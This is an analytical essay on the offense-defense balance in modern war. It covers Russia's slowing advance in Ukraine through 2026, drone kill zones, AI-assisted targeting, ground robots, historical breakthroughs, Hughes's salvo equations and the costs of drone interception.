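As the kill zone widened, Russia's advance sped up in 2025 and then slowed in early 2026. ISW counted 4,168 square kilometers of Russian gains in 2024, or about 11.4 a day, including land that Russia retook in its own Kursk region. The pace rose to 13.2 square kilometers a day in 2025, then fell to 2.9 in the first four months of 2026, compared with 9.76 in the same months of 2025. In April 2026, Russia had a net loss of 116 square kilometers.

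By autumn the net change in Russian-held territory was close to zero. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) cites ISW figures showing that Russian forces took 139.85 square kilometers in October and lost 167.14. *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites ISW figures showing that they took nearly 197 square kilometers in November, but made a net gain of just under 20. The news agency AFP also put the net gain below 20, according to ta3's *Moskva hlási len minimálne územné zisky* (2026).

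Other mappers disagree about whether Russia gained or lost territory overall. Black Bird Group, which analyzes the war from public evidence, found a net Russian loss of 88 square kilometers in November and 257 over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). A mapper known as Vitaly found a net Russian gain of 6 square miles (about 16 square kilometers) since August, on the reading most favorable to Russia (Axe, 2026, *Russia Is Losing In Ukraine. Three Numbers Explain Why*).

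The table's last column divides each figure by the length of the front, roughly 1,200 kilometers, to show how far the whole line would have moved if the change were spread evenly.

| Period | Estimate by | Net Russian change | Average shift of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ISW | +4,168 km² | 3.5 km |
| 2025 | ISW | about +4,800 km² | 4 km |
| January–April 2026 | ISW | about +350 km² | 290 m |
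| October 2026 | ISW | −27 km² | −23 m |
| November 2026 | ISW | just under +20 km² | 17 m |
| November 2026 | Black Bird Group | −88 km² | −73 m |
| September–November 2026 | Black Bird Group | −257 km² | −214 m |
| August–early December 2026 | Vitaly | about +16 km² | 13 m |

The rival estimates for November differ by 90 meters of average movement, a small gap for a front where, according to ISW, the two armies' positions are intermingled and neither holds a continuous line. Mappers have to decide, for example, whether three Russian soldiers in a cellar control the village. ISW separately tracks ground that Russians have only infiltrated, and including it raises October's net loss from 27 square kilometers to 76.

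The two governments' claims are much further apart. Ukraine's commander-in-chief says Russia took about 1,700 square kilometers in 2026, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). The Ukrainian figure is plausible as a count of ground taken before subtracting ground lost. At the average rate of October and November, Russia would have taken about 1,850 square kilometers in eleven months. No independent estimate cited here comes near the pace Russia's claim implies.

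The near-zero movement of the front does not mean that Ukraine is about to push Russia back. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, a newsletter that measures the front weekly, thinks Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength. But the newsletter reports that Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November, and that Russia took 14 square kilometers north and northeast of Kharkiv as the ground began to freeze.

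### What an advance costs

Critics of the investment ratio prefer concrete measures, such as attackers' losses per square kilometer. By the Ukrainian count, Russia had more than 420,000 casualties in 2024, or about 100 for each square kilometer it gained. In November 2026 the figure was about 3,400, but most of that increase comes from dividing by a net gain that happened to be close to zero. For October, the calculation gives no meaningful answer. Dividing by the ground that Russian troops took, without subtracting what they lost elsewhere, is fairer and gives about 390 casualties per square kilometer in October and 350 in November.

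So Russia's casualties relative to the territory it gains seem to have more than tripled in two years. The casualty counts come from one of the combatants, which has reason to inflate them, but a constant exaggeration would not affect the trend. The lack of figures for Ukraine's losses in its own attacks is a larger gap in the evidence. Ukrainian forces retook 167 square kilometers in October, but without those figures we cannot tell whether casualties have risen for attackers in general or mainly for Russia.

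Russia also has trouble replacing its casualties. ISW cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia recruited about 940 contract soldiers a day in early 2026, below the minimum of 1,100 it needed to meet its annual target. Russian casualties in October averaged about 1,750 a day. A shortage of infantry slows an army's advance whatever weapons it faces.

### How much of this is AI

People still fly most of the drones in Ukraine, as Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* after a visit that year. Fried later wrote that drones were still remotely piloted, with very limited autonomy, and that claims of full autonomy for the Russian Lancet-3 and the Ukrainian Saker Scout were exaggerated. In October 2026, Lee described human operators still tracking down Russian intruders from the air. None of these sources gives a percentage, so "most" could mean anything from 60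 to 99 percent.

Software is taking over part of the drone pilot's job. Some pilots hand the last part of the flight to terminal guidance software, so counting only drones without a pilot understates the use of AI. Fried reports that some systems combining autonomous navigation with terminal guidance hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time. Scharre watched a simple version work on a test range and described its developer as essentially "a guy in his garage." If one person can build this technology at home, both sides in a war will probably have it.

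AI also helps armies recognize targets and manage information. The Saker Scout can identify targets but does not start an attack by itself. Since August 2025, every Ukrainian unit has had to use Delta, software that combines drone video, sensor reports and weapons data into one live picture. ISW credits Delta and a new corps structure with improving how Ukraine plans its attacks.

Ukraine is therefore better evidence about precise mass than about advanced AI. The kill zone reached 15 kilometers or more with human pilots flying the drones. Fried estimates that each pilot needs three to four weeks of training. Watling identified the defenders' main limit as seeing more targets than they can hit. If software lets one person direct ten drones, defenders could hit more of those targets, but attackers could use the same software to find and kill drone crews.

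### Other explanations for the stalemate

The stalemate in Ukraine began before small attack drones were common, which suggests that drones did not cause it. The front has moved only a little since late 2022. In June 2023, when the kill zone was at most 10 kilometers deep, Ukraine launched a mechanized counteroffensive in the south. It ran into the Surovikin Line, a belt of mines, trenches and anti-tank obstacles, and retook only a few hundred square kilometers in several months.

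Mines did much of the damage in Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Watling and Reynolds reported in *Stormbreak* (2023) that Russian engineers had deepened their minefields from the 120 meters in their doctrine to as much as 500. Ukrainian vehicles had to follow narrow cleared lanes, where Russian artillery, missiles and attack helicopters could concentrate their fire. Drones helped the gunners aim, but a similar defense could have stopped a similar attack without drones.

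Neither side could break through with air power either, because both have enough anti-aircraft missiles to keep crewed aircraft from flying freely over the front. Ukraine has been working to change this. Oryx, a Dutch group that checks photographs of wrecked equipment, confirmed that Ukrainian forces destroyed 77 Russian missile systems and 23 radars in 2025. An attacker with a much stronger air force might destroy fortifications, reserves and drone crews much faster than either army in Ukraine can, so the stalemate is weak evidence about wars in which one side controls the air.

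Stephen Biddle made the general case against a technological revolution in *Back in the Trenches* (Foreign Affairs, 2023). He argued that losses in Ukraine were heavy but not unusual. Russia had lost at least half of its original tank fleet in about a year, while in 1943 Germany lost 113 percent of the tanks it had at the start of the year. Armies with much the same weapons had also broken through in some places and stalled in others, which Biddle attributed to how each side used its forces. In his account, deep, prepared defenses with reserves behind them have been hard to break since 1917, while shallow, thinly held ones have been vulnerable in every period.

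Biddle's argument about the variation in results still looks strong, and it fits the 2023 counteroffensive. His comparison with earlier wars looks weaker now, because he wrote before the kill zone reached its present depth. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calculated in 2025 that Russian troops near Kharkiv had advanced about 50 meters a day, compared with 80 for British and French troops on the Somme in 1916. Armies in the Second World War lost huge numbers of tanks but could still mass them. ISW reports that neither side in Ukraine has been able to mass the infantry or heavy equipment needed for a breakthrough within 30 kilometers of the front.

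Drones therefore seem to have deepened a stalemate first caused by mines, fortifications, air defenses and shortages of infantry. Their effect also depends on which side uses them better. In 2025, a Russian drone unit called Rubikon attacked the roads that supplied Ukrainian positions, which helped Russia take the city of Pokrovsk after a 22-month campaign. Ukraine then hunted Rubikon's operators, and in early 2026 the American company SpaceX cut Russian forces off from its Starlink satellite internet service. By May 2026, the Institute for the Study of War judged that Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones, and Russia's advance had nearly stopped.

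These changes make it hard to test Garfinkel and Dafoe's model against the war in Ukraine. Both sides' drone forces grew enormously between 2024 and 2026, and Russia's advance first sped up and then collapsed, as the model predicts when a front fills with forces. But in the same period the lead in drones passed from one side to the other and Russia ran short of recruits, so the pattern cannot show that the density of forces was the cause.

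Ukraine's attacks are better evidence for a defense advantage, because its lead in drones let it recover some ground but did not produce a breakthrough. In March 2026, Ukrainian armored vehicles got 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions in one southern sector, which ISW thinks would have been impossible under the conditions of 2025. But in May, ISW judged that neither army could yet carry out operational maneuver, the fast, deep movement that turns a local success into a campaign.

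### Static fronts and sudden attacks

Michael O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, said in a podcast interview covered by Defense.info that drones stop nearly all movement only where a line has stayed fixed for years. He regards Korea as the case most similar to Ukraine, since both sides there have had decades to fortify a predictable line. In a war over the Baltic states, NATO might counterattack from an unexpected direction, and heavy jamming by both sides would weaken drones and the links they depend on.

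Two Ukrainian attacks support him. In September 2022, Ukraine struck a sector near Kharkiv from which Russia had moved many of its best troops to defend Kherson in the south. Ukrainian columns drove through the thin line, threatened the supply routes behind it and caused a hurried Russian retreat. President Zelenskyy said on September 12 that Ukraine had retaken more than 6,000 square kilometers since the start of the month. That is about 500 a day, nearly 40 times Russia's average pace in 2025. (His total included some land in the south.)

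The Kharkiv attack came before small attack drones were widespread, so it is weak evidence about present conditions. The Kursk operation is a more demanding test because both armies were already using these drones in large numbers on the main front. On August 6, 2024, Ukrainian mechanized troops crossed the Russian border, where conscripts and border guards held weak positions. Ukraine had kept the plan secret, and its jammers disrupted Russian drones and radios in the first days. After a week, Ukraine's commander claimed control of about 1,000 square kilometers, an average of more than 140 a day.

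Vehicles could still move quickly in 2024 where the defender had few drones in place. The same two armies fought in Kursk and the Donbas that summer with the same equipment, so the main difference between the two was preparation. This supports both O'Hanlon and Biddle. It also fits the case of a defender who doesn't know where an attack will come and has left some points almost undefended.

But Ukraine could not hold the ground it took. It was now defending a narrow salient, a bulge in the line that Russia could strike from several sides. Russia brought in reinforcements, including North Korean soldiers, and the new front soon filled with drones. In early 2025, Rubikon concentrated its attacks on the few roads that supplied the Ukrainian force, and by spring Russia had retaken nearly all of the area. Attackers who win ground by surprise gain the benefits of defense only if they can supply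 the troops who hold it.

It is hard to know whether a surprise attack like Ukraine's 2024 incursion into Kursk could happen again. At the time, a defender needed weeks to move enough drone crews to a quiet sector. Longer-range drones and software that lets each crew handle more of them would shorten that delay, and better surveillance would make an attacker's preparations harder to hide. But states with long borders and small armies still cannot watch and defend the whole border. The Baltic states, for example, have no static front today, and an invader would try to win before one formed.

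### Azerbaijan's victory in 2020

Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh on September 27, 2020. Armenians had held this mountainous region since a war in the early 1990s. In 44 days Azerbaijan took back a large part of the territory, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire that Russia had brokered.

Azerbaijan began its campaign by attacking Armenia's air defenses, which were mostly Soviet designs. It flew old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes over the front as bait. When Armenian launchers fired or switched on their radars, Israeli-made Harop loitering munitions and Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones struck them. The TB2s then destroyed tanks, artillery and trucks, many of them in open-topped positions easily seen from above. Azerbaijani troops broke through in the flatter south and turned toward the mountains. Light infantry, much of it on foot, took the hilltop town of Shusha, which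 overlooks the main road to Armenia.

About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, compared with about 3,800 on the Armenian side. It is unusual for an attacker on such difficult ground to lose fewer soldiers than the defender, and Azerbaijan's lower losses show that drones do not always favor the defense. Its drones could hit dug-in Armenian troops, as drones now hit attackers in Ukraine, because the Armenians could neither hide from them nor shoot them down.

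Azerbaijan's victory is weaker evidence that offense had the advantage. Its military budget was about three times Armenia's in the years before the war, enough to win even if an attacker had to outspend the defender three to one. Armenia also lacked most of what protects Ukrainian and Russian troops now, including dense jamming, modern air defenses and large numbers of its own attack drones.

Azerbaijan's success with the TB2 drone depended heavily on its opponent. The TB2 helped Azerbaijan win in six weeks, but in Ukraine it succeeded only briefly against a better-equipped army that had time to adjust. Fried writes that it destroyed armored columns at the beginning of the invasion, but that Russian air defenses then made it so vulnerable that Ukraine mostly uses it for surveillance over the Black Sea.

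The time available to adapt may be the most important difference between the two wars. Fried estimates that armies in Ukraine can often find a countermeasure to a new drone within weeks, and both sides have had years to copy each other's methods. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh lasted 44 days, which was too short for Armenia to buy new air defenses, train drone crews and rebuild its positions with overhead cover.

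## How attackers could restore movement

Attackers have escaped from a similar deadlock before. On the Western Front after 1914, offensives that caused hundreds of thousands of casualties rarely moved the line more than about ten kilometers. In 1940, German tanks reached the English Channel a week after crossing the river Meuse. Frederick Kagan, a military historian writing for AEI, a think tank in Washington, points out that most of the technology behind both the deadlock and its end already existed in 1914, but armies needed about three years of war to learn how to use it.

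### From 1918 to 1940

Germany and the Allies found different ways to break through the trenches. Before the Somme offensive of 1916, British guns shelled the German line for a week, which showed the Germans where the attack would come. In March 1918, German guns fired for only about five hours, and many of them aimed at British artillery, headquarters and communications. Small groups of infantry then slipped between the strongpoints and left them for later waves. The Germans advanced up to 65 kilometers in two weeks, but they outran their guns and supplies while Allied reserves arrived by rail. The Allies relied more on tanks. At Amiens in August 1918, more than 400 British tanks helped gain about 13 kilometers on the first day, but only six were still fit to fight on the fifth day.

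Both sides could now break into a defended line, but neither could get far beyond it before the defender closed the gap. Better engines and radios largely solved that problem over the next twenty years. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the German formations of 1940, which combined tanks with armored infantry carriers, artillery, engineers and air defenses. These formations could get through a static defense and cut the supply lines behind it. Germany had fewer tanks than its opponents that May, so it didn't win by outnumbering them in tanks.

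Stephen Biddle, the defense analyst who doubts that drones have transformed war, built a general theory on this history in his book *Military Power* (2004). He calls the methods that armies had worked out by 1918 the "modern system." Attacking troops use cover, spread out and move in small groups while other weapons suppress the defenders. Infantry, artillery and armor work together to make up for one another's weaknesses, which soldiers call combined arms. Defenders also use cover and dispersion, and they hold a deep zone with reserves behind it instead of a single line. Biddle argues that tactics matter more than technology, and that deadlier weapons mostly hurt armies that leave their troops exposed.

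His theory explains why the attackers' success in 1940 did not last. In July 1944, Britain sent about 1,000 tanks, supported by heavy bombers, against a narrow sector of the German line in Normandy. The defense was deep, and the British lost hundreds of tanks to gain about 11 kilometers.

Drones are harder to fit into Biddle's theory. Cover that hides a squad from observers on the ground is less useful against a camera overhead, and a drone can fly around a wall. Its crew may also be kilometers behind the front, out of reach of the machine guns and mortars that suppressed defenders in 1918. Attackers can still follow Biddle's advice, but they have to suppress the drone crews.

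### Suppressing sensors and drone crews

Kagan calls this target the "tactical reconnaissance strike complex," a system that ties together drones, artillery, rockets and jammers. He argues that attackers will have to neutralize it temporarily, for long enough and far enough behind the front to reach an objective that matters to the whole campaign. ISW (2026) considers operational maneuver against such a system extremely difficult but not impossible.

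Attackers need intelligence to find the drone crews and enough long-range weapons to keep attacking them, because a crew that hides for an hour can start flying again. Defenders respond by scattering. Kagan expects that an air force could control the altitudes where crewed aircraft fly while the enemy's small drones still controlled the air below. The drone crews work in small groups throughout the army, so destroying them from the air would mean destroying most of the army.

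An attacker can stop many drones by jamming them, without finding their crews, but jamming is unreliable. Large jammers overheat when they run for long periods. Jamming also disables friendly drones. Kagan reports that a sizable share of the drones lost to jamming in Ukraine were jammed by their own side. Jamming does not stop AI-guided drones that need no radio link, so the attacker has to destroy them or their crews.

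### Intercepting drones

Kagan thinks restoring maneuver requires weapons that physically destroy drones, and he expects armies to eventually count these weapons as part of their "armor." He cites as a precedent Trophy, an Israeli system that lets a vehicle shoot down anti-tank rockets fired at it, which experts had long considered almost impossible. When he wrote in early 2025, neither army in Ukraine had fielded effective weapons of this kind at scale against small drones. By mid-2026, according to the Hoover Institution, Ukraine had uncrewed fighters that hunted Russian drones, and armored vehicles carried steel mesh, explosive armor, jammers and active protection systems.

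The best evidence that attackers can clear drones from their path comes from Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive near Lyman in 2026. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reports ISW's finding that armored vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. ISW took this as a sign of Ukrainian superiority in drones. The finding does not show how much of the effect came from interception and how much from jamming or attacks on drone crews. The protection had gaps. *How Ukraine outmaneuvered Russian troops in Operation Vivaldi* (Terajima, 2026) includes an interview with a soldier who survived a minefield and a river crossing under artillery fire, and was then hunted by a swarm of first-person-view drones.

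Defenders can respond with more drones, because enough of them will overwhelm any interceptor. They can also use interceptors against the drones that attackers use to scout and to suppress defenses. Kagan expects protection for vehicles and squads to erode the defender's advantage over time, but thinks new countermeasures will periodically restore it.

### Disrupting networks

An attacker could also try to disable the software that connects the defender's sensors to its weapons. Russia has had little success with this. Kagan judges that Russia, despite its reputation for skill in cyberattacks, has completely failed to stop Ukraine from using cloud-based systems.

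Researchers disagree about whether AI will make such attacks easier. Maschmeyer (2025), in *Deception and Detection*, argues that automation helps cyber defense more than offense. In his view, attackers need creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defenders need to recognize patterns, which models do very well. The claim about deception is the weaker of the two, because newer models may not struggle with it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* examines nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, and finds no single answer.

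Hackers supporting an invasion can choose when to strike and may need only one way in, but they have to make the defender's network fail during the hours when troops are crossing. If they can't get in and the troops have already left cover, they can't wait for another chance as a spy could. Defenders can make a network failure less damaging by keeping backup links, giving local units the means to fight without the network, and using drones that find their own targets.

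The clearest disruption in Ukraine came when SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink. A state that depends on a foreign company for its communications may therefore have a weakness that better cybersecurity would not remove.

### Striking supply lines

Strikes on roads and depots weaken a defense before the assault begins. In RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive*, Ukrainian commanders describe Operation Vivaldi, which disrupted Russian supply lines and retook ground. Ukraine says that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that these losses forced Russia to use troops and armor for supply runs again. The 4,000 figure is doubtful because the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally since 2022 is only 3,213, as Vivdych (2026) notes in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*.

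Cutting off a defender's supplies takes long-range weapons and weeks of steady pressure. Defenders respond by hanging nets over roads and dividing supplies into small loads. Kagan thinks precision strikes probably can't cut off the supply of small drones, because they need so little transport. Robots can carry much of what else the defenders need. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* cites a BBC report that robots delivered up to 90 percent of supplies to Ukrainian front-line positions around Pokrovsk in November 2025. Russia still took the city, so a garrison can fall even if robots keep it supplied for longer.

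### Surprise and speed

Kagan doubts that an attacker facing constant surveillance can hide the location, size or makeup of its forces. AI-planned deception might still mislead the defender about what those forces are for. An attacker could also surprise the defender with technology, by holding back a new weapon or countermeasure and introducing it in large numbers at the moment of attack. AI suits this approach because an attacker can distribute a software update much faster than a new airframe. But the defender can update its software too, so the advantage may last only weeks.

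Operation Vivaldi shows that some secrecy is still possible. According to *Russia spent 18 months building the road to Sloviansk* (Axe, 2026), the attack began on May 22, and nobody outside the army reported it until late August. The Russians under attack knew about it, but they may not have known its scale or purpose. *Ukraine Liberates More Territory from Russian Forces* (Revishvili, 2026) credits speed with keeping Russian forces from restoring command and forming stable lines.

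By October 14, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said it had retaken 277 square kilometers and 16 settlements. The corps reported these totals itself, but the mapping group DeepState confirmed the last three villages (h.ua, *Третій армійський корпус оголосив про завершення четвертого етапу операції «Вівальді»*, 2026). The average gain was about 1.9 square kilometers a day, compared with more than 140 a day in the first week of the Kursk operation. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 17, 2026* (Ha, 2026) describes the result as progress in restoring "elements of tactical maneuver." This resembles the position of armies in 1918, which could break into a line but not exploit the gap.

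### Sending robots first

An attacker that cannot make the crossing safe can send expendable robots instead of soldiers. If a drone destroys a robot halfway across, the attacker loses only the money spent on it.

Ukraine's use of ground robots has grown quickly. Defense Ministry figures in Armed Forces Press (2026) show roughly 2,900 missions in November 2025 and more than 9,000 in March 2026, while the number of units using robots rose from 67 to 167 in a year. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports 31,398 missions in October 2026, nearly eleven times the figure for the previous November. Units earn points toward new equipment for each successful mission they log, so better record-keeping may explain part of the growth. The vast majority of missions are supply runs. The October total is about 1,000 missions a day, or less than one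 per kilometer of front.

Combat missions are rarer, but several have ended with Russian soldiers surrendering. In one attack in Kharkiv Oblast, described by We Are The Mighty, aerial drones and a robot carrying explosives struck a bunker. When a second robot approached, the two survivors asked to surrender by holding up a cardboard sign. In April 2026, President Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine had captured a position with only drones and ground robots for the first time, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026).

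A larger attack near Lyman in November 2026 seems to have failed. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays Russian reports that Russian forces repelled 28 robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight with explosive charges. 24 Канал's *Перший в історії штурм виключно роботами* reports that no Ukrainian infantry took part. A typical Ukrainian ground robot costs about $24,000, so losing all 28 would have cost around $670,000, excluding any extra for weapons. If 28 soldiers had made the same failed attack, most of them could have died.

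People still steer most of these ground robots remotely, and hills and vegetation block radio signals more on the ground than in the air. AI could remove the need for a constant radio link. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports on a mission that the robots' manufacturer, Tencore, calls the first of its kind in the world.

### What a lost robot costs

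Suppose that a defender's drones cost $500 each and that one in ten destroys the robot it attacks. The defender then spends $5,000 on average to destroy a $24,000 robot. The ratio of the attacker's loss to the defender's spending is

robot price × chance that a drone succeeds / drone price = 24,000 × 0.1 / 500 = 4.8.

The attacker therefore pays about five times as much as the defender. The robot's price comes from the Hoover Institution, while the drone's price and success rate are assumptions. The table shows the results for different values of these numbers. When the attacker uses interceptors, it fires one at each drone, and its cost includes them.

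| Change from the starting case | Drones used per robot destroyed | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $24,000 | $5,000 | 4.8 |
| Robot costs $5,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 |
| Drone costs $2,400 | 10 | $24,000 | $24,000 | 1 |
| Only one drone in 48 succeeds | 48 | $24,000 | $24,000 | 1 |
| $250 interceptors stop 90% of drones | 100 | $49,000 | $50,000 | 0.98 |
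| $500 interceptors stop 90% of drones | 100 | $74,000 | $50,000 | 1.5 |
| Drone costs $1,000 and 70% succeed | 1.4 | $24,000 | $1,400 | 17 |

Smaller changes can together reverse the ratio. If the robot's price halves, the drone's price doubles and the drone's chance of success halves, the ratio falls to 0.6. Interceptors can make the attack cheaper than the defense only if each costs less than the drone it is fired at. Otherwise the attacker spends at least as much on interceptors as the defender spends on drones, and also loses the robot. The Hoover Institution's essay similarly concludes that active defenses have to cost less than the drones they destroy.

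AI could raise or lower the ratio. It could make interceptors more accurate, but it could also improve the guidance of the defender's drones. In the last row, this raises their success rate to 70 percent, the lower end of the range that Fried reported for some systems in Ukraine. Even if the guidance doubles the drone's price, the attacker pays about 17 times as much as the defender.

Robots can still improve an attacker's position, because the alternatives may be worse. Ukraine's association of robot manufacturers says a brigade can buy 77 robots for the price of one conventional armored infantry vehicle, or about $1.85 million. If the defender needed 50 drones to destroy the vehicle, the attacker would lose about 74 times what the defender spent, and perhaps the crew as well.

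The calculation also leaves out what a robot achieves before it is lost. The Lowy Institute reports that one Ukrainian robot made 18 supply trips in a month. If a drone had destroyed it after the last trip, each trip would have cost about $1,300. But a Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. If the enemy destroyed every robot that failed, the army would lose four robots, worth $96,000, for each one that arrived.

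Robots may help attackers most by using up the defender's drones and the time of its drone crews. A defender that sees more targets than it can hit has to choose between the robots and the infantry behind them. Attackers might then do better to buy cheap robots that do little except attract drones than to buy well-armed ones.

### Whether machines can hold ground

Many analysts object that taking territory still requires people. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that ground robots struggle with obstacles and can't clear a trench or building the way infantry can. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says current technology cannot replace people at scale, according to the Atlantic Council.

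Operation Vivaldi supports the objection. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps' robot unit, told 24 Канал that robots did up to 80 percent of the supply work and 90 percent of the evacuations, and replaced about 6,000 infantrymen. But Axe (2026), in *Armored assaults aren't dead*, explains that soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground after robots had cleared mines and blown up bunkers. A soldier told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman*, that the hardest task was dislodging dug-in Russians.

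The objection is weaker when the task is to keep an enemy out. In late 2025, Ukrainian officers said that one robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days with no soldiers present, though it needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours, or about 22 times. This is a single case based on the army's own account. But a robot with cameras could do part of the infantry's work of watching for Russians and calling in drones, although it could not search a cellar for two or three soldiers who had slipped past it. Robots therefore seem to help more with holding ground than with taking it.

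If AI lets robots clear trenches and buildings, an attacker could send far fewer people across the kill zone. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026. The Milwaukee Independent reports that Ukraine planned to contract 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in all of 2025, and is forming units that combine aerial drones, ground robots and infantry. The robots would also have to travel much faster to turn a local success into a breakthrough. The Lowy Institute describes 18 robot supply trips that took 88.5 hours of driving, nearly five hours each.

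## Attack by air, missile and sea

A missile can destroy a power station without soldiers crossing the ground in between, so the attacker's exposure matters much less when the aim is only to destroy. Missiles and drones must cross defended airspace, but only for minutes or hours, and they do not have to survive, dig in or receive supplies afterward. The defender also loses much of the benefit of staying still. A squad can hide in the undergrowth, but a refinery or an airfield cannot move and its location is known from satellite photographs, so its safety depends largely on interceptors.

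### Hughes's salvo equations

Armstrong (2011), in *A Verification Study of the Stochastic Salvo Combat Model*, puts Wayne Hughes's equations for exchanges of missile salvos in a simple form. Suppose that A ships each fire α accurate missiles at B enemy ships, and that each enemy ship can intercept z missiles. If it takes w hits to put a ship out of action, the number of ships lost is

(αA − zB) / w,

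with a minimum of zero and a maximum of B.

Cowden's *Distributed Maritime Operations* models a battle between two identical fleets of six ships. Each ship carries eight anti-ship missiles, can stop six incoming ones with its missiles, guns, jammers and decoys, and is out of action after 2.64 hits. If both fleets fire at once, each stops 36 of the 48 missiles coming at it and loses 12/2.64, or about 4.5 ships. If one fleet fires first, the other has about 1.5 ships left to fire back. Those ships carry about 12 missiles, and the first fleet can stop 36, so it loses nothing. Finding the enemy is therefore as important as shooting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Punching Combat's Equations* (1991) gives the Battle of Midway as a case where a weaker fleet won by finding the other first.

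Equal improvements don't cancel out here as they do under Lanchester's laws. If both fleets double their missiles and interceptions per ship, 24 missiles get through to each fleet, enough to disable nine ships, and each fleet has six. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, called battles unstable when the side with more combat power no longer wins reliably, and found that this happens as firepower outgrows the ships' ability to survive hits. He also found that having more ships is the most dependable advantage. A fleet whose ships are twice as good at striking, intercepting and absorbing hits only draws with a fleet that has twice as many ships.

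Small changes can have large effects. In Cowden's example, decoying one more missile per ship halves the losses. He uses the equations to analyze battles, not predict them, because six bombs sank four carriers at Midway but five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink one destroyer off Okinawa.

### The saturation threshold

The same subtraction applies to drones attacking a city or an air base. Suppose the defender has 600 interceptors, fires one at each drone, and hits 90 percent of the time.

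| Drones launched | Drones that get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 460 | 46% |
| 1,500 | 960 | 64% |

The first 600 drones produce 60 hits, and the next 400 all hit because the defender has run out of interceptors. An attack with 1,500 drones therefore does more than twice the damage of one with 1,000.

AI that makes interceptors more accurate helps greatly when the defender has enough of them for every incoming drone, but only slightly when drones far outnumber them. Suppose a defender has 600 interceptors and fires each at a different drone. If AI raises their accuracy from 90 to 99 percent, the number of drones that get through falls from 60 to 6 in an attack by 600, but only from 460 to 406 in an attack by 1,000. In the larger attack, buying 400 more interceptors with 90 percent accuracy would reduce the number from 460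 to 100.

These figures are averages, so they don't show the risk that weapons with shared software will fail together. Armstrong considers two missiles that each have a 50 percent chance of success. Both fail 25 percent of the time if their results are independent, but 35 percent of the time if the results have a correlation of 0.4 because a single countermeasure can fool both. Interceptors that all run the same recognition model could stop 90 percent of drones on average and still miss nearly all of them in one attack out of ten.

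### What interception costs

Wouters (2026), in a policy brief for a Brussels research center, lists prices for several American and Ukrainian interceptors. The table compares three of these, and the Patriot missile at a rounded price of $4 million, with an attack drone assumed to cost $35,000. The assumed hit rate is 90 percent for every type of interceptor.

| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost per drone destroyed | Ratio to the drone's price |
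|---|---|---|---|
| Sting, a small Ukrainian drone | $2,100 | $2,300 | 0.07 |
| Merops, a fixed-wing drone | $15,000 | $17,000 | 0.5 |
| Coyote, a jet-powered drone | $120,000 | $133,000 | 3.8 |
| Patriot | $4 million | $4.4 million | 127 |

Defending against drones costs far more than attacking with them if the defender fires Patriots, but not if it uses the cheapest interceptors. AI is part of the reason these interceptors are so cheap. The Merops interceptor uses onboard chips to track a drone and ram it, in place of a much more expensive guidance system.

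But cheap interceptors have a short range, and the attacker chooses the target. If 1,000 drones could go to any one of ten sites, a defender that wants an interceptor for each drone needs 1,000 at every site, or 10,000 in all. That many Merops interceptors would cost $150 million and that many Stings $21 million, compared with $35 million for the drones. The defender needs fewer if it can move interceptors between sites in time. Merops fits on a pickup truck, and software that predicts where a raid is heading would make it easier to move interceptors there.

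### Large drones and small ones

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, used radar engineering to show that armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish TB2, do not give the attacker an advantage in the air against modern defenses that link many radars, missiles, guns and fighter aircraft. These drones are not small, and the TB2's 12-meter wingspan is wider than an F-16 fighter's. Radars normally filter out slow objects, but operators can change that setting. Flying low helps little against radars on masts, hills or aircraft. Stealth would help more, but it would make the drones expensive, and machine learning is improving radars' ability to pick weak signals out of noise.

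Libya's civil war fits their argument. In 2019, Chinese-made drones flew over the western coast at little risk until Turkey gave the other side radars and anti-aircraft missiles, which soon shot them down.

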